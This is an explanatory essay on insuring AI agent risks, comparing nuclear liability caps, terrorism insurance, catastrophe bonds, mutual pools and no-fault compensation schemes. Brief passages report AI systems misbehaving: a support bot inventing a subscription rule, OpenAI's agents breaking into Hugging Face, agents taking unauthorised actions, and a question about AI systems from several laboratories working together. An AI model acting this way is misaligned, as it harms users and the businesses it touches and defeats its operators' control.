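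An AI version would have to name a company to take the reactor owner's place. If the law sent every claim to the model provider, victims would know whom to sue, but deployers would have less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues note that under such rules, the party that pays victims can usually seek reimbursement from others. That would help only if the provider's contracts allowed it to recover money from the deployer and the deployer had enough assets to pay.

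Price-Anderson's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the first layer. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, according to media reports cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The report calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because reactor owners could be charged for each of the three reactors involved. Congress would decide what to do about any damages above the cap.

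Private insurers offer less cover for reactor accidents today, after inflation, than they did in 1957. They offered $60 million then, worth nearly $700 million in today's money, and offer $500 million now. Almost all of the real growth in cover came from making reactor owners responsible for one another's accidents.

### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what insurers paid to the public. The plant's property insurance covered only about $300 million of the cleanup. Other utilities realised they could face the same bill, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, and soon afterwards set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and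 cleaning up each site, and only NEIL sells it.

INPO's inspection teams include engineers from other utilities, who know what to look for, and NEIL charges less for plants that do well. The utilities have strong reasons to take the inspections seriously. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant, and a frightened public might demand that its own plants close too.

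These inspections probably helped reduce serious incidents at American plants, but peer pressure sometimes failed without the federal regulator's support. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner made major changes only after the regulator shut it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

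Critics of Price-Anderson say its cap subsidises nuclear power by letting reactor owners ignore the largest possible losses. The industry has denied this. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, told a Senate subcommittee that the cost of the cover was already included in the price of electricity. The economist Benjamin Zycher argued in 1992 that there would be no actual subsidy unless an accident exceeded the limit.

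Writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes rejected both arguments. Electricity prices include only the cost of cover up to the cap, and the subsidy is the cost of the cover above it. Heyes wrote that if the government offered to pay for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. He is clearly right that the cap is a subsidy, but its size is harder to determine.

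Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell tried to answer it in 1990 by extrapolating from the premiums reactor owners paid for the cover they did buy. Their estimates ranged up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. In 1998 Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes showed that the earlier paper had misinterpreted the insurance arrangements, and their correction reduced the estimates about tenfold. Heyes later called both sets of estimates unreliable at best, because the method assumes that insurers' prices reflect the true chance of a disaster, and he thought nobody knew it.

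The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used engineering studies instead and put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's example of a $500 billion accident that happens three times in every 100 million years, which would have an expected cost of only $15,000 a year. An expected cost of $600,000 would require about 120 such accidents in that time. The office warned that its estimate was not precise, and calculated that even $6 million a year would raise the cost of nuclear power by only 1 percent. By the same measure, Dubin and Rothwell's highest estimate would raise it by 5 to 6 percent.

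The published estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, even though engineers can study how a reactor's pumps and valves fail. Estimates for a cap on AI developers' liability would be at least as uncertain.

The cap also weakens reactor owners' incentives to be careful, but perhaps not by much, because an owner would still lose the plant and much of its reputation in a major accident. Heyes worried that even these losses would be far less than the $100 billion of damage a worst-case accident might do, leaving the regulator to supply the missing incentive. An AI developer might have less to lose than a reactor owner, because a failure could destroy a model's reputation but leave the developer's data centres intact.

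### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies without charging extra for it, much as many policies now cover AI without mentioning it. The attacks cost them about $32 billion, of which reinsurers paid roughly two-thirds. Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, and insurers asked state regulators for permission to do the same. By early 2002, 45 states had agreed. Insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they were cutting liability cover for war and terrorism to $50 million, and governments intervened to keep the airlines flying. Some construction projects stalled because lenders required cover that developers could no longer buy.

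Deaths and destroyed property account for $56 billion of the roughly $150 billion that the attacks cost the United States. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the rest to public fear and think the withdrawal of insurance increased the losses. If so, a backstop might have prevented some of the indirect losses, but the estimate can't show how much.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and in return the government shares the largest losses. Under the current rules, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the programme covers. The government then pays 80 percent of losses above that, but only if the industry's losses exceed $200 million. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year.

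Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of these premiums has $700 million of claims after an attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, for a total of $300 million, and the government pays the remaining $400 million. The government doesn't charge insurers for this protection in advance, but it can recover some or all of the money afterwards through surcharges on commercial policies.

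The programme covers only attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. No secretary has certified one, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, so the programme has never paid a claim. It has kept terrorism insurance on sale, but nobody has seen how it would handle a large attack.

Some evidence suggests that free government protection made insurers less careful about which risks they took. Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky found in 2011 that American insurers diversified their terrorism cover much less than their ordinary property cover. An insurer has less reason to limit how many neighbouring buildings it covers if the government will pay most of an extreme loss. The finding doesn't show whether building owners neglected security. Under a similar programme for AI, insurers might cover too many customers of one model provider.

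Britain's scheme, Pool Re, charges in advance. Insurers founded it with government support in 1993, after a bombing campaign by the Provisional IRA. They pay premiums into a shared fund, which pays the Treasury for a guarantee. Since 2018, Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism.

Congress passed the American terrorism insurance programme as a temporary measure and has extended it repeatedly. Under the 2019 extension, it expires on December 31, 2027. An article in the online magazine AI Frontiers proposes it as a model for insuring AI risks, since past losses are a poor guide to the risks of both terrorism and AI.

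### How a catastrophe bond works

Catastrophe bonds could supply private money for some of the upper layers. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of cover against a long outage at a large model provider. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of three-year bonds to pension funds and other investors and puts the money into safe government debt. Each year the insurer pays the company $10 million, which the company passes on to the investors along with the interest.

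If the outage happens, the company gives the $100 million to the insurer and the investors lose it. If three years pass without one, the investors get their money back. With a 2 percent annual chance of an outage, they have about a 94 percent chance of being repaid. The insurer pays five times its expected loss, but it doesn't have to rely on a reinsurer's ability to pay.

Catastrophe bonds are still rare in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues put them at about 0.5 percent of the cyber market. In late 2023, four insurers sold the first ones offered to a broad group of investors. The bonds raised $415 million and paid roughly 9 to 13 percent a year on top of the interest on the collateral.

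AI bonds might have to pay even more. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the rest of their portfolio. But Trout and colleagues report that AI companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the American stock market's returns since ChatGPT's launch. A disaster that wiped out an AI bond might also make the investors' shares crash.

A bond's contract must define the event that makes investors lose their money. Some bonds use the insurer's own losses, but investors often prefer a measurement that neither side can dispute, such as the air pressure at the centre of a storm. Using such a measurement speeds up payment but can leave losses uncovered. When Hurricane Beryl hit Jamaica in July 2024, the government's $150 million bond paid nothing because the pressure hadn't fallen far enough. The pressure did fall far enough during Hurricane Melissa in October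 2025, and the bond paid in full.

For some technology failures, the trigger is just as easy to measure. In 2023 the reinsurer Hannover Re arranged a $13.75 million bond whose payout depended on how long a cloud service was down. But if a model gave thousands of businesses plausible but bad advice for a month, no instrument would record it.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds to cover extreme AI losses that insurers can't. Its suggested triggers for payment are court decisions, measurable events and industry-wide claim totals. A court might not reach a decision until after the bond has expired. Using claim totals would require someone to identify and add up the AI claims, which is difficult while most of the exposure is in policies that don't mention AI. AI Frontiers readers also asked what would happen if a person willingly helped the AI system or if systems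 from several laboratories worked together.

Supporters also hope the bonds' prices would show how likely investors think a disaster is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful, because AI developers know far more than investors about their own systems. Somebody would still have to assess the risk before investors bought the bonds, so bonds can add capital but can't replace inspections.

### A mutual, sector pools or a federal backstop

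The main proposals for AI borrow from nuclear power, shipping and terrorism insurance.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who inspects | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual of frontier developers | The developers | The mutual, with help from insurers and reinsurers | Each developer has a reason to watch its rivals |
| Sector pools | AI vendors and large deployers in each sector | Professional managers working for each pool | Safer members pay less, and careless ones may have to repay the pool |
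| Layered federal backstop | Insurers and the industry, then taxpayers | Insurers and licensed private verifiers | Depends on how much the industry pays before taxpayers do |

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual through which the leading developers would insure one another against catastrophes. If five equal members shared every loss, a developer that caused a $10 billion disaster would pay $2 billion, and so would each of its rivals. The rivals would therefore want to know how carefully it tested its models, and all five would have a reason to fund safety research together, since each would share in the savings. In a mutual of 100 equal members, the same developer would pay only $100 million. A smaller mutual thus gives each member more reason to prevent disasters but spreads losses across fewer members.

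The nuclear precedent may not fully apply to AI. Most American utilities served separate areas, so they lost little by letting one another's engineers inspect their plants, but AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. A mutual owned by AI developers would probably have to employ its own inspectors, and it might need protection from antitrust law.

A bigger problem is that the members could all lose their income at once. Most reactors kept selling electricity after Three Mile Island, but after a severe AI disaster, governments might restrict agents everywhere. Developers would then owe the mutual billions just as their revenue collapsed. A mutual that relied on payments after a disaster, as the second nuclear layer does, could then be unable to pay victims. Collecting much of the money in advance would be safer but much more expensive.

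*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) takes shipowners' clubs as the model. British shipowners formed the first one in 1855 to insure one another against claims that ordinary insurers wouldn't cover, such as injuries to crew. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and all twelve share the cost above that. They also buy reinsurance up to $3.1 billion, and for larger claims they can call on members for more, up to about $9 billion.

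The clubs can enforce safety rules because few ports will accept a ship without their cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil. According to CSIS, tankers could no longer unload at most major oil ports, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

Afroze proposes compulsory pools for finance, health care and human resources, and gives possible thresholds for joining. For example, an employer might have to join if it used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault. This would especially help people with small losses, who rarely find it worthwhile to sue. After paying a claim, the pool could recover the money from a member that had broken its rules.

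The pools would be less useful against a fault in a shared model. In one version of the proposal, each pool pays the first $50 million of a loss, and all the pools share the part between $50 million and $500 million. If a fault caused a $500 million loss in only one of three pools, that pool would pay $200 million and the other two would pay $150 million each. If the same fault caused a $500 million loss in all three, each would pay $500 million, the same as if they had shared nothing. Shipowners' clubs rarely face this problem because ships seldom sink at the same time for the same reason.

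CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but wait for better data on AI losses before putting it into effect. Developers and insurers would pay first, then an industry fund, and the government would pay only for losses that exceed both layers. In a sketch that CSIS credits to Trout and colleagues, the first layer is about $500 million and the second is in the low tens of billions, though Trout and colleagues call the proportions of their diagram illustrative.

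CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable without government help, because it would never pay out. This repeats Zycher's mistake about nuclear power. Even if the government never pays, a free guarantee has value every year and can make developers and insurers less careful. A fair fee for the $20 billion federal layer would be $20 million a year if the annual chance of a full payout is 0.1 percent, and $200 million if it is 1 percent. The expert surveys that Trout proposes would at least make the guess about that chance explicit.

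Taxpayers may have to cover losses even if the government refuses to create a backstop. Trout and colleagues point out that a government can't credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster, so developers may already expect a rescue. A formal promise would let the government charge for its help in advance and demand better security in return. The government could also share summary results from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which private insurers can't run.

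The law would still have to define which disasters count. CSIS suggests defining a category of foundation-model failure, setting a minimum total loss and having an official certify the event. These criteria would fit a faulty update that spread to thousands of businesses, but they might exclude a crash in which many agents reacted to one another and every model worked as designed.

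## Who bears the losses that no policy pays

Whether a country can afford the losses from AI agents is a separate question from who suffers them. Suppose agents do $10 billion of harm a year in the United States. Spread evenly, that is about $30 a person. If it falls on 100,000 households instead, each loses $100,000. Insurers could stay solvent in either case, and more easily if no one had to compensate the households.

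Economists often judge a change by asking whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed this test in 1939, and it doesn't require the winners to actually compensate anyone. A market for agent risk can therefore pass the test even if the people harmed by agent failures get nothing.

### Losses that never reach an insurer

Erin Kenneally, the critic of AI exclusions, classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. According to Hinton, she found that the harms with the weakest insurance cover, such as harmful outputs, discrimination and agents' unauthorised actions, also looked the most severe. Her figures leave out losses that nobody noticed or reported, which probably include many agent failures.

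Some losses are too small to sue over. In April 2025 a support bot for the coding tool Cursor told customers that a subscription worked on only one device, a rule it had made up, and some customers cancelled. The company's co-founder apologised and refunded the customer who had posted the answer online. Hardly anyone would sue over a $20 monthly subscription, and Jake Moffatt was unusual in pursuing Air Canada for months over $650.

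A class action can make small claims worth bringing. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to demand that people repay welfare benefits, often calculating the debts from averaged incomes. The government unlawfully collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, or roughly A$2,000 each. Few could have afforded to fight the demands alone. After a test case and a class action, the government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation.

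Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which rules out class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld such a clause against a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in tax on phones advertised as free. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later studied arbitration over several kinds of financial product and found only about 25 cases a year in which a consumer claimed $1,000 or less. Because so few customers pursue small claims alone, such a clause can lower a company's liability premium.

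These clauses can matter in serious cases too. In September 2025 a mother told a Senate subcommittee that a Character.AI chatbot had harmed her son. She said the company had forced the family into arbitration and argued that its liability was limited to $100. The company denied asserting that limit.

People also can't claim for a loss if they don't know software caused it. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal complaint that its software had automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. One of them discovered the problem by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday over its screening software, received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Most rejected applicants have no such clue. iTutorGroup's software also used a simple age limit, and discrimination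 by an agent that weighed hundreds of details would be much harder to detect.

Other losses give the victim no legal claim. American courts generally don't let people sue for negligence over financial losses if nobody injured them or damaged their property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that those businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company. If an agent disabled a hospital's booking system, the café in the lobby probably couldn't recover the income it lost from having fewer visitors.

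The harm can also be wasted time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free software project curl, estimated in 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports it received were worthless AI-generated text. Several people had to check each report, and only about 5 percent of all reports described a real flaw. In January 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reports. Most of the AI-generated reports came from people using chatbots rather than from agents acting on their own, but agents could send far more of them, and the maintainers would have no one they could practically sue.

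### Small firms

Vendors' liability caps help shift losses to small deployers and consumers, which CSIS calls a "regressive distribution of AI risk". The leading model providers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but CSIS notes that these promises exclude wrongful death, discrimination, defamation and harm from an agent's own actions. Because only a handful of firms sell the best models, even large companies report accepting terms they would refuse from other suppliers, and small firms have even less choice.

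The argument rests mostly on contract terms because nobody has measured how much each group has lost. The terms are still good evidence of who would pay for a large failure.

Small firms also have trouble buying their own insurance, partly because assessing an agent costs about the same for any size of customer. Suppose a technical test costs the insurer $10,000. That is 2 percent of a large retailer's expected loss of $500,000, but 20 times the expected loss of $500 from a hairdresser's booking agent. The insurer will probably skip the test for the hairdresser and either charge a crude price or exclude AI. A vendor could solve this by having an insurer test the product once and including cover for every customer in the subscription, but this would increase the insurer's accumulation risk.

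Having no contract with the AI company can leave a firm with a better legal claim but little leverage. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete log of the agents' actions and for $100 million of computing power to help the wider community defend itself. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when CSIS published its paper.

### What injured workers gained and gave up

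American factories and mines in the early 1900s had a similar problem. An injured worker could recover damages only by proving that the employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had known of the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker had been careless too.

In *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) combined several surveys of what employers paid the families of men killed at work. About 44 percent of the families received nothing. The average payment, including those families, was 56 percent of a year's earnings. A lawsuit could take up to four years, and the witnesses often worked for the employer and feared for their jobs.

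In the accident studies that Fishback and Kantor collected, employers were negligent in fewer than half of the cases. So even without delays, courts that applied the law perfectly would have left most victims with nothing. The same would be true for victims of AI agent accidents if most of those accidents happened despite reasonable care.

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced these lawsuits with workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of a man killed at work who had earned the national average of $14.83 a week received $6.67 a week for almost six years. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) values those payments at about two and a half years' income. By 1915, only 2.9 percent of bereaved families surveyed in Ohio and 9.4 percent in Connecticut received nothing.

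In return, workers gave up the right to sue their employers. The Congressional Research Service's *Workers' Compensation* (2016) calls this exchange the "grand bargain". A worker able to prove negligence might have won full wages and damages for pain, but the new laws replaced at most two-thirds of lost wages, often after a waiting period of up to two weeks. Spieler's *Re Assessing the Grand Bargain* (2019) finds that benefits are still limited and notes that the system protects employers from further liability.

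Non-union workers also paid for much of the improvement in accident benefits, because their wages fell when workers' compensation laws took effect. Fishback and Kantor think they were still better off. Insurers had sold workers little accident cover because they couldn't tell good risks from bad ones, so families had relied on savings that one early accident could wipe out. After the laws took effect, families could save less and spend more.

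The effect on safety was mixed. Employers with more accidents paid higher premiums, and fatal accidents fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining. Fishback and Kantor suggest that accidents may have cost more to prevent in mines, and that higher benefits could have made miners less careful.

The laws also left many people out. According to a shorter history by Fishback, the early laws exempted farm workers, domestic servants and, in many states, anyone whose employer had fewer than three to five workers. Most covered accidents but not diseases. California began to add diseases in 1915, but only 23 states covered any by 1939. A lung disease that appears 30 years after the work is much harder to assign to one employer than a fall from a scaffold.

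### How long asbestos victims waited

By the end of 2002, about 730,000 Americans had filed claims for diseases caused by asbestos, and businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion on them. RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* estimates that 42 cents of each dollar spent reached the claimants, 31 cents went on defence costs, and 27 cents went on the claimants' lawyers and related expenses.

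The manufacturer Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust took over its asbestos claims in 1988. The trust's planners expected at most 100,000 claims over three decades. By 1994 it had paid 30,000 people more than $1 billion and received 200,000 further claims, worth an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Trust Proposes Settling Asbestos Claims at 10% of Value* (1994) reported that people who had waited for years would get a tenth of their claims' value. In 2025 the trust paid 5.1 percent of a claim's value, according to Drugwatch, a website about injury claims.

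About 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly over asbestos by 2011. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 60 trusts had taken over such companies' claims and that the available records showed payments of about $17.5 billion. The trusts paid between 1.1 and 100 percent of the value they assigned to a claim, with a median of 25 percent. More recently, the Leslie Controls Asbestos Personal Injury Trust set its rate at 6.25 percent and the Celotex Asbestos Trust at 7 percent.

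These percentages understate what some victims recover. A shipyard worker who handled several companies' products can claim from several trusts and sue companies that are still solvent. But people who fall ill later tend to get less from the same trust. *Dubious Distribution*, a paper by Scarcella and Kelso for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that 21 of the 35 trusts operating in early 2008 had since cut their payments to an average of 60 percent of the earlier level.

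Victims can wait for years even when the responsible company, unlike Manville, has enough money to pay them. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific, which makes paper towels and building materials, transferred its asbestos liabilities to a new company called Bestwall and kept most of its operating assets. According to Ward and Smith's *The Fourth Circuit’s 2025 Bankruptcy Decisions*, Georgia-Pacific agreed to fund both Bestwall's bankruptcy and any trust for victims. Bestwall then filed for bankruptcy, which halted the lawsuits.

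Nearly nine years later, tens of thousands of people were still waiting and many had died, according to The Charlotte Observer's *Asbestos cancer victims in limbo as legal battle stalls in Charlotte court*. A group of claimants accuses Bestwall of having no interest in a plan to pay them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026). Companies that use this manoeuvre answer that a trust treats victims more equally than juries do. That may be true once the trust exists. Mealey's (2026) reported that in October 2026 the executor of one dead claimant was still asking an appeals court to let a lawsuit proceed.

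AI developers could use the same manoeuvre after a disaster. Requiring a developer to be able to pay would not by itself make it pay promptly.

### When accurate prices exclude people

Charging each customer according to risk ends the subsidy that careful firms pay to careless ones under a flat price. But it can make insurance unaffordable for firms whose work is risky however careful they are.

Suppose an insurer covers 90 offices whose agents sort documents and 10 rural clinics whose agents answer patients' messages. The expected loss is $1,000 for each office and $41,000 for each clinic. A flat premium would be $5,000 per client, before any loading. With accurate prices, each office would pay $4,000 less and each clinic $36,000 more.

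If the agent saves a clinic $30,000 a year, the clinic will give it up or run it without insurance. Giving it up is the right outcome if nobody else benefits, because the expected harm exceeds the savings. But suppose patients also gain $25,000 a year from quicker answers. The agent is then worth $55,000 a year, more than the expected harm, but the clinic still can't afford to insure it. If the clinic runs it uninsured, patients harmed by the agent may have no one who can compensate them.

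A fixed grant would solve this better than a return to flat prices. With $15,000 a year from the government, the clinic would pay a net $26,000 and keep its agent. If it installed a safeguard that halved its risk, it would still save $20,500 a year, whereas under a flat price it would save nothing.

American flood insurance has the same problem. In 2021 the federal programme began basing each house's premium on its own flood risk. GAO calculated that the median premium, $689 at the end of 2022, would have to rise to $1,288 to cover the full risk. Buyers can use the new premiums to see which houses are risky, but people who already live in them may not be able to pay or move.

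### Remedies

The main proposals help different victims.

| Uncovered loss | Compulsory insurance | No-fault fund | Notice to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to sue over | Little help | Helps if claiming is easy | Helps if regulators act on it |
| Nobody traces it to an agent | No help | Little help | Helps most |
| No legal claim | No help | Helps if the law lists the harm | Little help |
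| Barred by contract or arbitration | Little help | Helps | Little help |
| Small firm's own loss | No help unless the law also overrides vendors' caps | Helps if firms may claim | Helps the firm limit the damage |

Compulsory liability insurance mainly helps people who have a good claim against someone who can't pay it. Massachusetts required it of drivers from 1927, and CSIS notes that every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Even so, about one in seven American drivers has no insurance, and the required amounts can be very low. California, for example, required only $15,000 of cover per injured person from 1967 through 2024. A similar rule for AI agents would also cost small deployers the most relative to their size, for the same reason that voluntary cover does.

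A no-fault fund could pay people who can't prove negligence, if its staff can recognise an eligible loss. They could easily recognise a wrongly emptied bank account if the bank kept records, but would find it harder to tell whether an agent had unfairly rejected a job application.

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund shows that a fund can work well after a single visible event. It paid about $7 billion to roughly 5,560 injured people and bereaved families in less than three years, and in exchange they gave up their right to sue the airlines. Congress reopened the fund in 2011, largely for people who fell ill later. The fund had decided 225 personal injury awards by 2013 and 46,578 by 2022 (VCF, 2025). In 2019 it announced cuts of 50 to 70 percent because its money was running out, and Congress then agreed to fund it for decades.

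In 2005 Congress considered a $140 billion no-fault fund for asbestos victims. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the plan, cites a financial analyst who told the Senate that the fund would pay only $103 billion to victims and leave $35 billion of debt. The plan failed. A fund for victims of AI failures would face at least as much uncertainty about future claims, so it would need a source of money that could grow with them. A levy on AI vendors could provide that money, and it would give vendors a reason to be careful if those with worse records paid more.

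Better information about incidents would cost much less. Trout and colleagues want companies to disclose severe incidents and a federal agency to keep a voluntary, anonymised database of others. CSIS proposes a similar database with two tracks, modelled on one for aviation safety. Both proposals would help insurers count losses, but a victim couldn't learn from an anonymised report that an agent had made a mistake.

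California passed the first data breach notification law in 2002, and every state now requires companies to tell people when someone steals certain personal information about them. A similar duty could apply when a company finds that its agent wrongly rejected, charged or exposed someone. Without notice, many victims would never learn that they had a claim, though companies would object that each notice invites one.

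### Lower prices for everyone

Optimists can reply that people who are never compensated still benefit from cheaper services and faster adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. If liability slows adoption further, patients and customers lose whatever the agents would have done for them. Some of that delay may be worthwhile, though, if firms use it to fix faults.

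Suppose an agent handles accounts for one million customers and cuts each one's bill by $50 a year. It also makes 500 serious mistakes a year, each costing a customer $40,000. The customers save $50 million and lose $20 million, so the average customer is $30 better off. If everyone is equally likely to be a victim, a customer might accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing $40,000 in return for saving $50, even without compensation. Many would still prefer to give up part of the saving for protection against such a loss.

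How much customers would have to give up depends on what it costs to get money to victims. If only 42 cents of each dollar reached victims, as in asbestos litigation, $20 million of compensation would cost about $48 million and leave each customer with about $2 of the $50. Workers' compensation has done much better, paying out about three-quarters of its cost in benefits in 1995, by Fishback's figures. At that rate, the same compensation would cost about $26 million and leave each customer with about $24. The optimists' reply is therefore a strong argument against expensive lawsuits but a weak one against a cheap no-fault scheme.

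Lower prices are also weaker compensation for uninsured losses when the victims aren't customers or when the same people keep losing. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants. If ten employers use systems that make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same applicant is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same system and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is 5 percent, and slightly cheaper goods would do little to compensate her for being unable to find a job.
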